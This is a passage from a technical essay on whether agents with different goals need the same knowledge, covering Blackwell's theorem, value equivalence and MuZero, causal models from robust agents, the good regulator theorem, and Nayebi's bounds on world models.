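Seeing both bits is at least as good as any other report for all three agents, and Blackwell's theorem extends this to every other goal. The exact report of bit 1 is likewise never worse than the 80% report. But the first two agents rank a report of bit 1 and a report of bit 2 in opposite orders. Neither report is a garbling of the other, since altering a report of one bit can't produce information about the other bit.

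One half of the proof is short. If Q is a garbling of P, an agent that sees P can add the noise itself and then do whatever it would have done with Q, so P can't be worse.

For the other half, suppose Q is not a garbling of P, and that all states are equally likely. A mixture of two garblings of P is also a garbling of P, so the tables that can be made by garbling P form a convex set, one without dents or holes, and Q lies outside it. A standard result in geometry says that a flat surface then separates Q from the whole set. This means there are weights w(s,n) for which the total Σ w(s,n) × Q(n|s) is greater than the same total for any garbling of P. These weights define a goal in which the agent announces one of Q's messages and earns w(s,n) for announcing n in state s. An agent that sees Q can repeat the message it sees. An agent that sees P has to work out its announcement from P's message,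 and any way of doing this is a garbling of P, so it earns less on average. Q is therefore better for at least one goal.

*Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) reaches the same conclusion through a game in which one player chooses how to garble P and the other chooses how to act. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) proved one direction of the theorem, that garbling a source never improves it, but proved the converse only for two states. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) credits Sherman and Stein with proving the converse for any finite number of outcomes, and gives a new proof without that restriction.

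By the theorem, a source is better for every goal only if it contains what the other source contains, and carrying more information in total is not enough. Suppose a report covers both coins but is right about each only 95% of the time. By Shannon's measure it carries about 1.43 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for an exact report of the first coin. The agent that guesses bit 1 still prefers the exact report, which gives it a score of 1 instead of 0.95.

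As a result, many pairs of sources have no ranking. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) proposes a looser comparison based on the worst-case ratio between what two sources are worth. This doesn't help with the coins, because a report of bit 1 is worth nothing to the agent that guesses bit 2. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (2014) takes another approach from Blackwell's work and considers only decisions with at most k possible actions. But the agents in the coin example have only two actions each and still disagree.

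Blackwell's ranking may not even hold for agents that reason badly. Whitmeyer gives the same gamble to an agent that changes its beliefs only half as much as the evidence warrants. One source would lead a correct reasoner to assign the good state a probability of 0 or 3/4, and a more informative source would lead it to 0, 5/8 or 7/8. The agent earns 5 on average with the first source, because it gambles whenever it should, but only about 4.6 with the second, because it wrongly declines the gamble when the correct probability is 5/8. Whitmeyer proves that, within a broad class of rules for changing one's beliefs, only Bayes' rule, the standard one, ensures that more information is never worse and that extra information always helps with some decision.

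### When there isn't room for everything

If agents could gather all information without effort and keep all of it, the same complete description of the world would serve every goal, though many agents would never use some of the facts in it. Real agents have to choose what to leave out.

Suppose an agent can see exactly which state the world is in, but can remember only which of n groups the state belongs to and must act on that alone. Two coins can land in four ways, and there are seven ways to sort these into two groups: by the first coin, by the second coin, by whether the coins match, or by separating any one of the four results from the rest. Each sorting is the best one for some goal. That goal assigns a different action to each group and gives the agent a point for taking the action assigned to the true state's group. Only an agent that sorts the states this way can score every time.

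The same recipe works for any sorting of the states of any world, so no sorting into n groups beats all other sortings into n groups for every goal, unless n is so small or so large that only one such sorting exists. Blackwell's theorem gives the stronger result that one sorting is at least as good as another for every goal only if it keeps all of the other's distinctions, perhaps adding some of its own. Two different sortings with the same number of groups can never be related in this way, so each is better than the other for some goal.

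More room for information is better for every goal, at least until the agent can take the best action in every state. This is true even when partial knowledge looks useless. Suppose a safe has 32 possible codes and explodes if anyone enters the wrong one. Knowing most of the digits isn't enough to risk an attempt. But an agent with room for two groups can put one code in the first group and the other 31 in the second. It then opens the safe when that one code is right, and otherwise leaves it alone. Each additional group lets it open the safe for one more code.

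With more memory, it can be best to replace old distinctions instead of refining them, even if the goal stays the same. Suppose a machine has six equally likely faults, each with its own combination of a warning light (red or green) and an alarm (low, middle or high). A repair chosen by the light earns 8 if it matches and a repair chosen by the alarm earns 21, but a repair that doesn't match loses 1,000. Doing nothing earns 0. A mechanic who can remember only two groups should sort the faults by light and earn 8 every time, because setting one alarm apart and otherwise doing nothing would earn only 7 on average. With room for three groups, she should sort by alarm instead, earning 21 every time and forgetting the light. Two mechanics with the same goal could therefore keep unrelated information because one has room for one more group.

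### How a shared world can restore agreement

The recipe that makes every sorting best for some goal relies on unusual goals that reward an agent for doing a particular thing in a particular state. Most of the goals in the argument from shared knowledge are about outcomes, such as having a finished bicycle or a cured patient, and many combinations of state and action can lead to the same outcome. If goals can rank only outcomes, a distinction that doesn't affect which outcomes the agent can bring about is useless for every goal.

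This lets every agent ignore the barnacles on the harbour wall, if they affect nothing that anyone wants. John Wentworth's version of the good regulator theorem starts with a similar restriction on which parts of the world goals can be about. But the restriction doesn't determine what an agent should keep when it can't remember everything else. For example, agents that guess coins will all forget the barnacles but still disagree about which coin to remember.

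Goals agree about which information to keep only if the same information helps an agent reach almost anything. Suppose a bay has ten islands, and boats leave its harbour through four northern channels and five southern ones. Each day exactly one northern and one southern channel are open, and all twenty combinations are equally likely. A boat that takes the open southern channel always reaches the island its skipper chose. A boat that takes the open northern channel can also head for any island, but one trip in a hundred ends back in the harbour. A boat sent to a closed channel never gets out. A lookout sees which channels are open and hoists one flag to tell the skipper, who then chooses a channel and an island. Skippers differ only in how they rank the places where the boat might end up.

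With four flags, the best code for every skipper is one flag for each northern channel. The boat then reaches the chosen island on 99% of days. If the lookout used the flags for the five southern channels instead, two channels would have to share a flag, and the boat would arrive on only 80% of days. The northern code also suits a skipper who wants to stay in the harbour, since he can steer for a channel he knows is closed.

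With five flags, every skipper should switch to one flag for each southern channel, because the boat will then always arrive. All goals agree on which summary to use with four flags, and again with five, but the two summaries are unrelated, since you can't learn anything about the southern channels from knowing which northern one is open. A skipper with four flags and a skipper with five could want to go to the same island and have no information in common about that day's channels.

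In another bay, goals agree at one capacity, disagree at slightly larger ones and then agree again. This bay has only the four northern channels, but each of the ten islands has a pilot who sometimes visits the harbour and can always guide a boat back to that island. A skipper who waits for a pilot who isn't there loses the day. There is never more than one pilot in the harbour. Each pilot comes only when one particular channel is open, and each channel has two or three pilots. Suppose the fourteen kinds of day, four without a pilot and ten with one, are equally likely.

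With four flags, every skipper wants one for each channel, and again arrives 99% of the time. They disagree about what a fifth flag should mean. A skipper bound for the seventh island wants it to mean that the pilot from that island is in the harbour, which doesn't help a skipper bound for the third. They disagree whenever there are between five and thirteen flags, because at least one pilot has no flag, and the skippers bound for that pilot's island would rather leave out a different one. With fourteen flags, every kind of day has its own flag, and all the skippers agree again.

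The second bay is more encouraging for the overlap claim, because the disagreement matters so little. A skipper who gets the fifth flag he wants raises his chance of arriving from 99% to about 99.07%, and he would keep the four original distinctions while adding one. Skippers with different destinations would therefore share most of what they know, and if extra flags were at all expensive, they might all stop at four. Both bays were invented with agreement built in, so they prove that a shared world can make different goals favour the same summary, but not that our world usually does.

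### From every goal to most goals

The overlap claim is about most goals, so a few exceptions wouldn't refute it. Suppose a skipper has time to read only one of two noticeboards. The first explains how to reach any of islands 1, 2 and 3, and the second explains how to reach island 4. Each board is better for some goals. If nobody wants to stay in the harbour and every ranking of the four islands is equally common, the first board is better for three skippers in four. Information that lets people reach more outcomes tends to suit more goals, for much the same reason that power does in the random populations of goals that Tarsney studied.

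But the figure of three in four depends on the population. If most of the skippers live on island 4, most of them should read the second board. Counting goals can also produce a cycle. Suppose three skippers score summaries X, Y and Z. The first gives them 3, 2 and 1, the second 1, 3 and 2, and the third 2, 1 and 3. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so no summary beats both of the others. Comparing average scores avoids the cycle, but someone must first decide how much each goal counts and put the scores on a common scale.

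### The regularity that the overlap claim needs

The overlap claim is true only if the same few unknowns determine how an agent can reach most of the outcomes that most goals rank, as the open channel does for every island. Agents also need enough capacity to track those unknowns, as the pilots have, and whatever they leave out must make little difference to their results. A rich world doesn't guarantee these conditions. It could have billions of states, long chains of cause and effect and plenty of resources, and still be like a huge collection of coins, each of which matters to a different agent.

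The tides in the harbour fit this description fairly well, and a short table is enough to predict them, but the malaria parasite's genome doesn't, since only the laboratory has any use for it. Whether useful knowledge is more often like the tides or the genome depends on the world and on the goals that agents have in it, so no theorem about information in general can settle the question.

The goals also have to be about outcomes that many routes can lead to. If a skipper in the first bay wants to see the puffins that nest along the southern channels, arriving by the northern route and arriving by the southern one are different outcomes for him. Even with only four flags, he might want the southern code that the other skippers reject. The more such details goals can depend on, the closer we get to the case where every sorting is best for somebody.

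## What a single goal requires an agent to know

Even in a rich world, an agent's goal can make most of its surroundings unimportant. Imagine a house whose hall has two doors. The left door leads to the kitchen and the right door to the library. Both rooms open onto a corridor that leads to the exit, and the kitchen also has a pantry. An agent in the hall gets a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and no other reward. As in Letcher and colleagues' maze, a room's value depends only on its distance from the goal, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the kitchen and the library are each worth 0.81. The agent therefore has no reason to learn which door leads to which room. If its world model swaps the doors, it will enter a room it didn't expect but still reach the exit in three steps.

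Suppose the agent instead wants a jar of honey in the pantry. The pantry is one step from the kitchen and three from the library, so the kitchen is worth 0.9 and the library 0.729. An agent that mixes up the two doors will end up in the library and take four steps to reach the honey instead of two, although the same mistake was harmless for the other goal.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a general theory around cases like this. Take a policy π and a function v that gives every state a number, such as the room values above. One step of planning replaces the number for state s with

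r(s) + γ Σ P(s'|s,π(s)) × v(s')

This is the reward in s plus the discounted average of v over the states that might come next. Two models are *value-equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same result for every state, and for every policy and function in those sets. With the exit values, the true model of the house and the model with the doors reversed are value-equivalent for any policy, since both doors lead to a room worth 0.81. The two models are not value-equivalent with the honey values.

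The definition lets us count how much of the model a goal leaves undetermined. In a house with ten rooms, a full model has ten probabilities for each room and action, one for each room the agent might end up in. They must add up to 1, so nine are free to vary. Getting the planning step right for one goal's values puts one condition on those nine numbers and leaves up to eight free. Each further set of values can remove one more, unless it is a weighted sum of the earlier sets and a constant. It takes nine such sets to rule out every model but the true one. Grimm and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind.

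Leaving things out of its model can even help an agent with limited capacity. In a four-room maze and a simple game of catch, Grimm and colleagues recorded what happened when an agent acted at random, and trained two kinds of model on the records. They trained one kind to predict the next state as accurately as possible, and the other only to get the planning step right for a chosen set of value functions. Plans based on the second kind did better in every comparison, especially when the models had to be simple.

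A single goal requires more knowledge if the agent doesn't yet know which plan is best. For example, an agent that follows the plan "go left, then stand still if you're in the kitchen, but carry on to the exit if you're in the library" never gets out of the real house, but the plan works in the model with the doors reversed. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) therefore considers models that give the right value for every policy that picks one definite action in each state, including bad policies. The paper proves that planning with any such model gives an optimal policy. It also argues that no looser requirement of the same kind guarantees this without further information about the agent or its environment.

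This stricter requirement rules out the reversed doors, even for an agent that wants only the exit. But many models can still meet such a requirement. If the kitchen wallpaper changed colour every hour, a model could be completely wrong about the colours, as long as they made no difference to the value of any policy the agent might consider.

### What MuZero learned

MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, is the best-known example of an agent built on this idea. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, was given the rules of each game, whereas MuZero had to learn a model by playing. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how it works. One part of the system turns a board position or a series of video-game screens into a list of numbers. Another part takes this list and a possible move, and produces a new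 list and a predicted reward. The system also uses each list to predict the value of the position and a policy for choosing the next move. By repeating these steps, it can search many moves ahead without making those moves in the real game.

During training, MuZero runs its model for five steps along a recorded game. It then adjusts the model so that the predicted rewards, values and policies come closer to the rewards it received and to the improved values and policies its search produced. Training doesn't require the model's lists of numbers to match the true state of the game, or to contain enough information to redraw the board. MuZero nevertheless matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record for the average score across 57 Atari games. In Go, it searched as well with its learned model as AlphaZero did with the real rules, even when given about a hundred times as much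 search time as in training.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports that MuZero agents learned much less than the rules of their environments. It examined 80 agents trained on three simpler tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. It compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards those actions actually brought. The predictions were very accurate over a step or two, but the errors grew with the number of steps, even for the agent's own policy and within the range covered in training. The models were therefore not fully value-equivalent even for the behaviour that had produced their training data.

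The errors were larger for actions that the agent was unlikely to take. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were also inaccurate when used to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later. He and colleagues then tested whether the model could support planning without the agent's learned policy. MuZero's search normally favours moves that are likely under that policy, so they made it treat all moves alike at the start. This worked to some extent for the pole, though much less well than planning with a perfect model, and it failed completely in the other two tasks. The learned policy had apparently been limiting the search to actions for which the model was accurate.

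These experiments don't establish what the tasks require, because a better training method might have produced a better model. They also didn't cover Go, where MuZero's planning was most impressive. But they show that an agent can perform well with a model that is reliable mainly for what the agent already does. A model that is unreliable about unfamiliar actions even for the goal it was trained for is unlikely to be good enough for a new goal that requires those actions. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar but more general effect, in which an agent's own experience improves its model in the situations its decisions depend on.

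Agents may still learn more than their goals require, because the extra knowledge makes learning easier. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes EfficientZero, a later version of MuZero that also trains its model to predict its own next internal state. He et al. suggest that richer training signals like this could help a model cope with unfamiliar situations when data is scarce. If so, the need to learn from limited data might lead agents to build more complete models than their goals require.

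### Goals within goals

A defender of convergence can reply that few important goals are as simple as walking out of an unlocked house. Suppose the exit is locked and the key is in the pantry. Fetching the key and getting out now takes four steps from the kitchen and six from the library, so the kitchen is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and the library is worth 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. The agent still wants only to leave, but it now has to know which door leads to the kitchen so that it can reach the pantry. If the pantry were dark, it would also need a lamp, and if someone else kept moving the key, it would need to know that person's habits. A demanding goal in a rich world may involve so many subgoals that pursuing it is much like pursuing many goals.

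The theory of value equivalence can accommodate this reply, because subgoals change which values a model must get right. But an agent needs to know only about the subgoals that its main goal creates. The key gives it a reason to find out about the pantry, but not to read the books in the library. The reply supports the sameness claim only if different goals create the same subgoals.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which proposes the reward-is-enough hypothesis, concludes that the emergence of intelligence may depend little on which reward an agent pursues. In its examples, a squirrel that wants only to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, plan where to hide them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels about them. A kitchen robot that wants only cleanliness might need language to work out from a conversation that a mess is coming, and enough social skill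 to persuade children to make less mess. Another agent gets a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To do this really well, it might have to understand how waves and tides move pebbles, get people to help, open a quarry or even build a company.

One objection is that this argument depends mostly on the richness of the environment. *Reward is enough* says that success in the natural world demands sophisticated abilities, so an agent that succeeds there will have them. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) criticizes the paper for repeating assertions instead of giving specific evidence. *What's Next if Reward is Enough?* (2023) states the hypothesis with the explicit condition that the environment be sufficiently complex. If "sufficiently complex" means "complex enough to demand these abilities", the hypothesis is nearly a tautology. The examples of the squirrel and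 the robot make it plausible that our world is complex enough for some goals to demand these abilities, but they don't establish how many goals do.

The pebble collector also has to be patient. Suppose it can pick up one pebble per step from the beach forever, or spend 100 steps building a quarry that then yields 1,000 pebbles per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the beach is worth 10 and the quarry only about 0.27, because its pebbles come late. The agent should stay on the beach, where it needs to know very little about quarrying or company law. With a discount factor of 0.999, the beach is worth 1,000 and the quarry about 900,000. So two agents with the same goal in the same world can need very different knowledge if their discount factors differ.

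The hypothesis is mainly about abilities, and agents with the same abilities can know different things. Silver and colleagues emphasise that in a rich environment, the knowledge an agent might need far exceeds what it can hold. An early human born in the Arctic had to know about polar bears and building with ice, while one born in Africa had to know about lions and building with mud. Even in one place, a hunter needs different knowledge from a farmer, and a person who goes blind needs different knowledge from one who can see. On this account, a rich world makes learning more important, but it also gives agents more ways to come to know different things.

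### One goal in a changing world

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) give an exact condition in place of the vague one that the environment must be rich. Their condition is that an agent with one fixed goal makes good decisions after any of a large set of changes to its environment. They prove that such an agent must have learned a *causal model*, which describes what affects what and so predicts the results of interfering with the world. Knowing which things occur together isn't enough to predict these results. Fever is a sign of infection, for example, but bringing down a fever doesn't cure the infection.

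One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. She can't experiment on them, so she has to use what she already knows to work out how the treatment will affect their risks. A simple case with invented numbers shows how her decisions can reveal this knowledge.

Suppose the doctor has to decide, before examining anyone, whether to put the patients on a watch list. The penalty is 3 for listing a patient and 10 for leaving an infected patient off the list, so she should list them if the chance of infection is above 0.3. She doesn't list patients on her usual ward. We then tell her that a contaminated drip has infected a certain share of the patients at random, and find that she starts listing them when that share passes 12.5%. If the usual chance of infection is p, the chance of infection at that point is 0.125 + 0.875p. This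 equals 0.3 only if p is 0.2, so she must be treating the usual chance as 0.2.

Next we describe to the doctor a ward where a drug has weakened everyone's immune system. She lists these patients unless another drug has cured more than half of them, so she must put their original chance of infection at 0.6. If the first drug instead strengthens everyone's immune system, she lists the patients only when the drip has infected more than two ninths of them, which implies a chance of 0.1. If nothing else affects both immunity and infection, the usual chance of 0.2 is a weighted average of 0.6 and 0.1, so one patient in five must have a weak immune system. Her decisions about whom to list therefore contain information about how common weak immunity is and how it affects the chance of infection.

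The proof uses the same idea. Richens and Everitt find the mixtures of changes at which the best decision switches, and use them to calculate the causal structure and its probabilities. If the agent is only close to optimal, the calculation gives an approximate model. When the agent's regret (the amount by which its expected result falls short of the best possible) is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it. They also used the procedure to recover causal models from the decisions of simulated agents.

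The result has several conditions. The agent must cope with every *local* change and every mixture of such changes. A local change alters one variable without reference to the others, for instance by fixing it at some value. The best policy must depend on how the environment behaves. And the agent's decision must not affect the parts of the environment that its goal depends on, just as putting patients on a list doesn't infect them. This last condition excludes a thermostat, because its heater warms the room. A thermostat probably fails the second condition too, because much the same rule works in most weather. Richens and Everitt expect their theorems to extend to agents whose decisions change the environment, because the last condition mainly simplifies the proofs.

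The result also doesn't imply that training will produce a causal model. If the available data aren't enough to tell cause from effect, the agent can't learn such a model and will do badly when the environment changes. So the theorem supports the premise that success requires knowledge, at least for goals the agent must achieve under many changes to the environment. It gives less support to the premise that learners will acquire the knowledge they need.

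### What the goal leaves out

The theorem covers the *ancestors* of the agent's utility, meaning everything that affects the utility directly or through other causes. For the doctor, these include infection, the immune system and whatever weakens it. They can also include the symptoms she bases her decision on, because these affect the utility through her decision. In Richens and Everitt's own example of a prediction task, the agent has to learn how the thing it predicts causes the features it observes.

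The result doesn't cover variables that have no effect on the agent's utility. Infected patients may need clean sheets more often, but the number of sheets doesn't affect who is infected or whether the watch list is right. If the doctor doesn't use that number as evidence, she can judge risk perfectly on every possible ward without knowing anything about the sheets. The result may also leave out some of the ancestors. When an agent is good but not optimal, its decisions may not reveal weak causes. In rare, finely balanced cases, even an optimal agent can ignore a variable because it changes how widely an outcome varies but not its average.

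Richens and Everitt draw a conclusion close to the sufficiency claim. They prove that an agent can use a causal model to plan for any other goal without more data, and suggest that this might explain how training for a narrow goal can produce general competence. But the model has to include the variables that the new goal depends on. If the hospital asked the doctor to order the right number of sheets, her causal model of infection would help, but she would also need to know how many sheets an infected patient uses.

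A laundry manager who had to order the right number of sheets after every possible change to the hospital would need to know about infection and immunity, as well as about washing machines and sheets. Her model would then be good enough for the doctor's goal, but not the other way round. So even with perfect robustness, the two goals would require overlapping but different models.

Most laundry managers don't need that much robustness. If next week will be much like this week, a manager can count this week's sheets and order the same number, without asking why the patients need them. The theorem implies that an agent must know so much about the causes of an outcome because it assumes the agent must cope with changes to all of them. Richens and colleagues later suggested that coping with new environments may require a different degree of causal knowledge than coping with new tasks. But Nayebi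 (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test, and adding tasks doesn't remove that limit.

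## What an agent must know to serve many goals

An agent that may have to pursue any of many goals needs more knowledge than an agent with only one, and several theorems show how much more. Some come close to proving that such an agent must have a complete model of its world. They are the best mathematical support for the argument from shared knowledge, but they concern one agent with many goals, whereas the sameness claim is about many agents with one goal each.

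### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these theorems comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, analysed regulators, which act to keep the outcomes of a system steady. One of their examples is a cow in icy wind. Nerves in its skin detect the cold, and its body produces more heat before its blood cools. A thermostat turns on the heat only after the room is too cold. Conant and Ashby considered the cow's method better, because a regulator that responds only to errors can never eliminate them.

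In their theorem, the system's state and the regulator's action together determine the outcome. The best regulator gives the outcomes the lowest possible entropy, a measure of how much they vary. Suppose a keeper controls a pond's sluice gate. He opens it on half of the rainy days, so the pond is sometimes low and sometimes full when it rains. He could make the level vary less by always choosing, on rainy days, the action that leads to whichever level is more common over the year. An optimal regulator therefore never produces two different outcomes in the same state. If two actions lead to the same outcome, it can always use one of them without changing the result. Conant and Ashby conclude that the simplest optimal regulator takes one action in each state, which is all they mean by calling it a model of the system.

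Their title claims much more. Richens and colleagues point out that the definition lets the regulator take the same action in every state. If leaving the gate open all year happened to keep the pond steadiest, a keeper who did so would count as having a model of the weather. The proof also assumes that the regulator can see the system's state, so it never has to work out what that state is. And low entropy means a steady result, which may not be a successful one, since a pond that is always empty has the lowest entropy possible.

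Conant and Ashby admit that some optimal regulators are not models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, therefore conclude that the proof doesn't establish the claim in its title, that every good regulator must be a model. They prove instead that an observer can interpret any agent that keeps its world within acceptable limits as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But these beliefs are part of the observer's interpretation and may be trivial, so an agent can have a model in this sense that contains almost no knowledge.

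### Remembering for a task not yet known

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) changes the problem so that the regulator has to store something. Information arrives in two rounds, and the regulator learns what its task is only in the second. Suppose a handyman looks at the sky in the evening and writes himself a note, because by morning he will have forgotten what he saw. In the morning a customer tells him which job she wants done, and he must decide from the note alone whether to do it that day. Painting a fence earns him 1 if the day is dry and loses him 1 if it rains, so he should paint if the chance of rain is below 50%. Cutting hay earns him 1 if the day is dry but loses him 3 if it rains, so he should cut only if the chance is below 25%.

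| Evening sky | Chance of rain | Paint the fence? | Cut the hay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Clear | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| High cloud | 40% | Yes | No |
| Low cloud | 80% | No | No |

The handyman needs three notes: one for a red or clear sky, one for high cloud and one for low cloud. With only two, he would sometimes make the wrong decision about one of the jobs. A fourth note to separate red skies from clear ones would not help with any job that depends only on whether it rains.

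Wentworth proves the general version in two steps. If two observations imply the same probabilities for the system, the same action is best after either one in every task, so the smallest adequate memory doesn't distinguish them. If they imply different probabilities, the memory must distinguish them as long as at least one possible task has a different best action for each. Wentworth calls the tasks "games", and a set of games is rich enough if it contains such a game for every pair of observations that imply different probabilities. With a rich enough set, the smallest adequate memory distinguishes two observations exactly when they imply different probabilities.

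The theorem applies only if the agent makes the best possible decisions and has to carry information from one time to another. There must also be a penalty for storing more information, since otherwise the handyman could write down everything he saw. Finally, the later information must determine which game the agent plays from a rich enough set, since a handyman who only ever painted fences would need just two notes.

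The essay *Natural Abstraction*, which connects this theorem with Blackwell's, shows that the memory need not store the probabilities themselves, although Wentworth says it must. Suppose that in the next valley the chances of rain after the same four skies are 5%, 5%, 30% and 90%. A handyman there would write the same three notes for the same skies, so the notes can't contain the numbers. The numbers affect how he uses the notes, and he may have learned how to use them years ago. If he made the best decision about every possible job, we could work out the probabilities from his decisions. After high cloud, for example, a handyman in the first valley would do a job worthwhile below a 41% chance of rain and refuse one worthwhile only below 39%. Memory and policy together therefore hold the probabilities.

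Even this requires many more games than Wentworth's condition does. With only the fence and the hay, the handymen in the two valleys behave identically, so you can't tell from their notes and decisions together which valley they live in. Two jobs are enough to determine what the handyman must remember, but not what probability he must assign to rain.

### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

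Richens and colleagues assume nothing about memory. Their agents pursue goals with up to n steps and succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Some goals offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer, and the agent's choice shows which it is more likely to manage. From enough choices, one can calculate any transition probability P with an error of at most √(2P(1−P)/((n−1)(1−δ))). For the ship's 0.02 chance of running aground, with n = 101 and δ = 0.2, this is about 0.022, more than the chance itself, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that even this capable agent knows ships can run aground. The bound is undefined at n = 1, and no other calculation would help there, because an agent that is perfect at one-step goals can make the same choices whatever the probability of a given transition.

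Nayebi assumes only that the agent does well on average, and allows it to choose at random. Suppose a vending machine keeps the coin without giving a drink three times in ten. With its first action, the agent bets on whether it will lose more than k coins in 100 attempts. It achieves its goal if it then makes all 100 attempts and wins the bet. There is one such goal for each k from 0 to 100.

A perfect bettor chooses "more than k" for the thirty values of k from 0 to 29, and "at most k" from 30 upwards. Nayebi takes the number of "more than k" bets, subtracts a half and divides by the number of attempts. This gives 0.295, close to the true chance of 0.3. If the agent chooses at random, he adds up its probabilities of betting "more than k" instead of counting bets. The same procedure works for every combination of state, action and next state.

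Real agents get some bets wrong. Nayebi measures regret as the fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible. Suppose the better side of a bet wins 60% of the time and the worse side 40%, so that the margin, the distance from an even chance, is 0.1. Choosing the worse side then gives a regret of 1 − 0.4/0.6 = 1/3, so an agent with an average regret of 0.01 on such bets can choose it at most 3% of the time. When the two sides are almost equally likely, however, a wrong choice barely reduces the chance of success, so low regret is little evidence of what the agent knows. With the vending machine, this happens when k is close to 30. The share of bets that are this close shrinks as the number of attempts the agent has to make grows.

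These two sources of error give the theorem its form:

average error ≤ t/√n + d/c + a term of order 1/n

Here n is the number of attempts and d is the average regret. The other two quantities, t = √((1+2g)/(1−2g)) and c = 4g/(1+2g), depend on a margin g, below which the proof ignores the agent's choices. The term t/√n allows for bets that are too close to be informative, and d/c allows for mistakes on the other bets.

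With g = 0.1, t is about 1.22 and c is 1/3. If the average regret is 0.01, the first two terms come to about 0.15 for 100 attempts (0.12 + 0.03) and 0.04 for 10,000 (0.01 + 0.03). In Nayebi's proof, the remaining term is about 3.5/n, which adds 0.035 for 100 attempts and almost nothing for 10,000. More attempts don't reduce the 0.03 that comes from regret, but the theorem holds for every margin g, and choosing g = 0.25 lowers the total for 10,000 attempts to about 0.03. With a single attempt, t/√n is more than 1, so the bound is useless. Nayebi sees the same weakness behind the good regulator theorem, because a constant policy can be good enough for immediate control.

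An average error of 0.04 can be large in a world with many states, because the average covers every possible next state and nearly all of these have a probability close to zero. In a world with 1,000 states, the probabilities of the next states add up to 1, so they average 0.001. A model that set them all to zero would have an average error of only 0.001.

Low average regret can be just as uninformative. Suppose every action in this world has one fixed result, and every state can be reached from every other. An agent could always bet "at most k" and then wander at random until it had made its attempts. For each action, it would win every bet about the 999 states the action doesn't lead to and lose nearly every bet about the one state it does. Its average regret would be about 0.001, even though it had no idea where any action led. The theorem therefore implies useful knowledge of a large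 world only if the average regret is extremely low, or if the tasks are chosen so that neither bet is nearly always right. Nayebi imposes a condition of the second kind for agents that can't see the whole state of the world.

Nayebi also shows that an agent can know the exact transition rule and still not know what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose a machine has two buttons, and pressing either one turns on a red or a green light with equal probability. In one version of the machine, a hidden coin toss sets the colour whichever button the agent presses. In another, the right-hand button reverses the result of the toss. If the agent presses the left-hand button and sees red, the right-hand button would have given red in the first machine and green in the second. Both machines have the same transition rule, so two agents could be equally good at every goal about what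 the lights will do and still disagree about what would have happened.

### When part of the world is hidden

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result of Richens and colleagues to agents that choose at random and can't see the whole state. The proof requires a failure rate δ below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between two alternatives always does at least half as well as the best possible agent, and we can learn nothing about the world from its choice.

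The goals in this theorem concern the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. Wandering at random is an optimal way to achieve them, and the agent needs its knowledge only for the first choice. Cifuentes acknowledges that the theorem would fail if the goals were about what the agent observes. An agent that could see nothing then wouldn't need to know anything about the underlying world.

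Nayebi does use bets about observations, but finds that ordinary ones aren't enough. Suppose a sealed box contains a lamp that is either red or green and never changes colour. The best bet is red whether the chance of red is 0.6 or 0.9, so even perfect bets don't reveal the chance. To find it, one can offer the agent a choice between betting on red and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and then vary that chance. The lotteries serve the same purpose as jobs that become worthwhile at different chances of rain. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of d, the average squared error is at most 2d + 1/(4K²). Ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.005 give a typical error of no more than about 0.11.

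Nayebi also extends Wentworth's point about memory to imperfect agents. If the handyman doesn't distinguish high cloud from low cloud, he has to bet the same way after both. The chance of rain is 40% after high cloud and 80% after low cloud, so either bet is a mistake after one of them. Whatever he does, his regret averages at least 1/6 over the two skies. An agent with lower average regret must therefore remember which cloud it saw.

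From this Nayebi derives a result that sounds much like the sameness claim. Take a family of bets and a margin. After any sequence of observations, each bet is clearly right, clearly wrong or too close to call. Two agents' memories will sort the sequences into the same groups, perhaps under different labels, if they meet four conditions:

- Both agents face the same task family.
- Their average regret approaches zero.
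- Neither memory makes distinctions beyond those that the clear bets require.
- Whenever two sequences differ in which bets are clear, there is a bet that is clearly right after one and clearly wrong after the other.

In the proof, low regret requires each memory to make every distinction that matters for the clear bets, and the ban on surplus distinctions rules out any others. Both memories must therefore match the same grouping, so they match each other.

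The two agents agree on which bets are clearly right, but not necessarily on the probabilities. If the only bet is on rain tomorrow and the margin is 0.1, both agents will put low cloud in one group and the other three skies in another. But one could think the chance of rain after high cloud is 40%, and the other 5%. The ban on surplus distinctions is also demanding, because an agent breaks it just by remembering whether the sunset was red.

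### One agent with many goals, and many agents with one goal each

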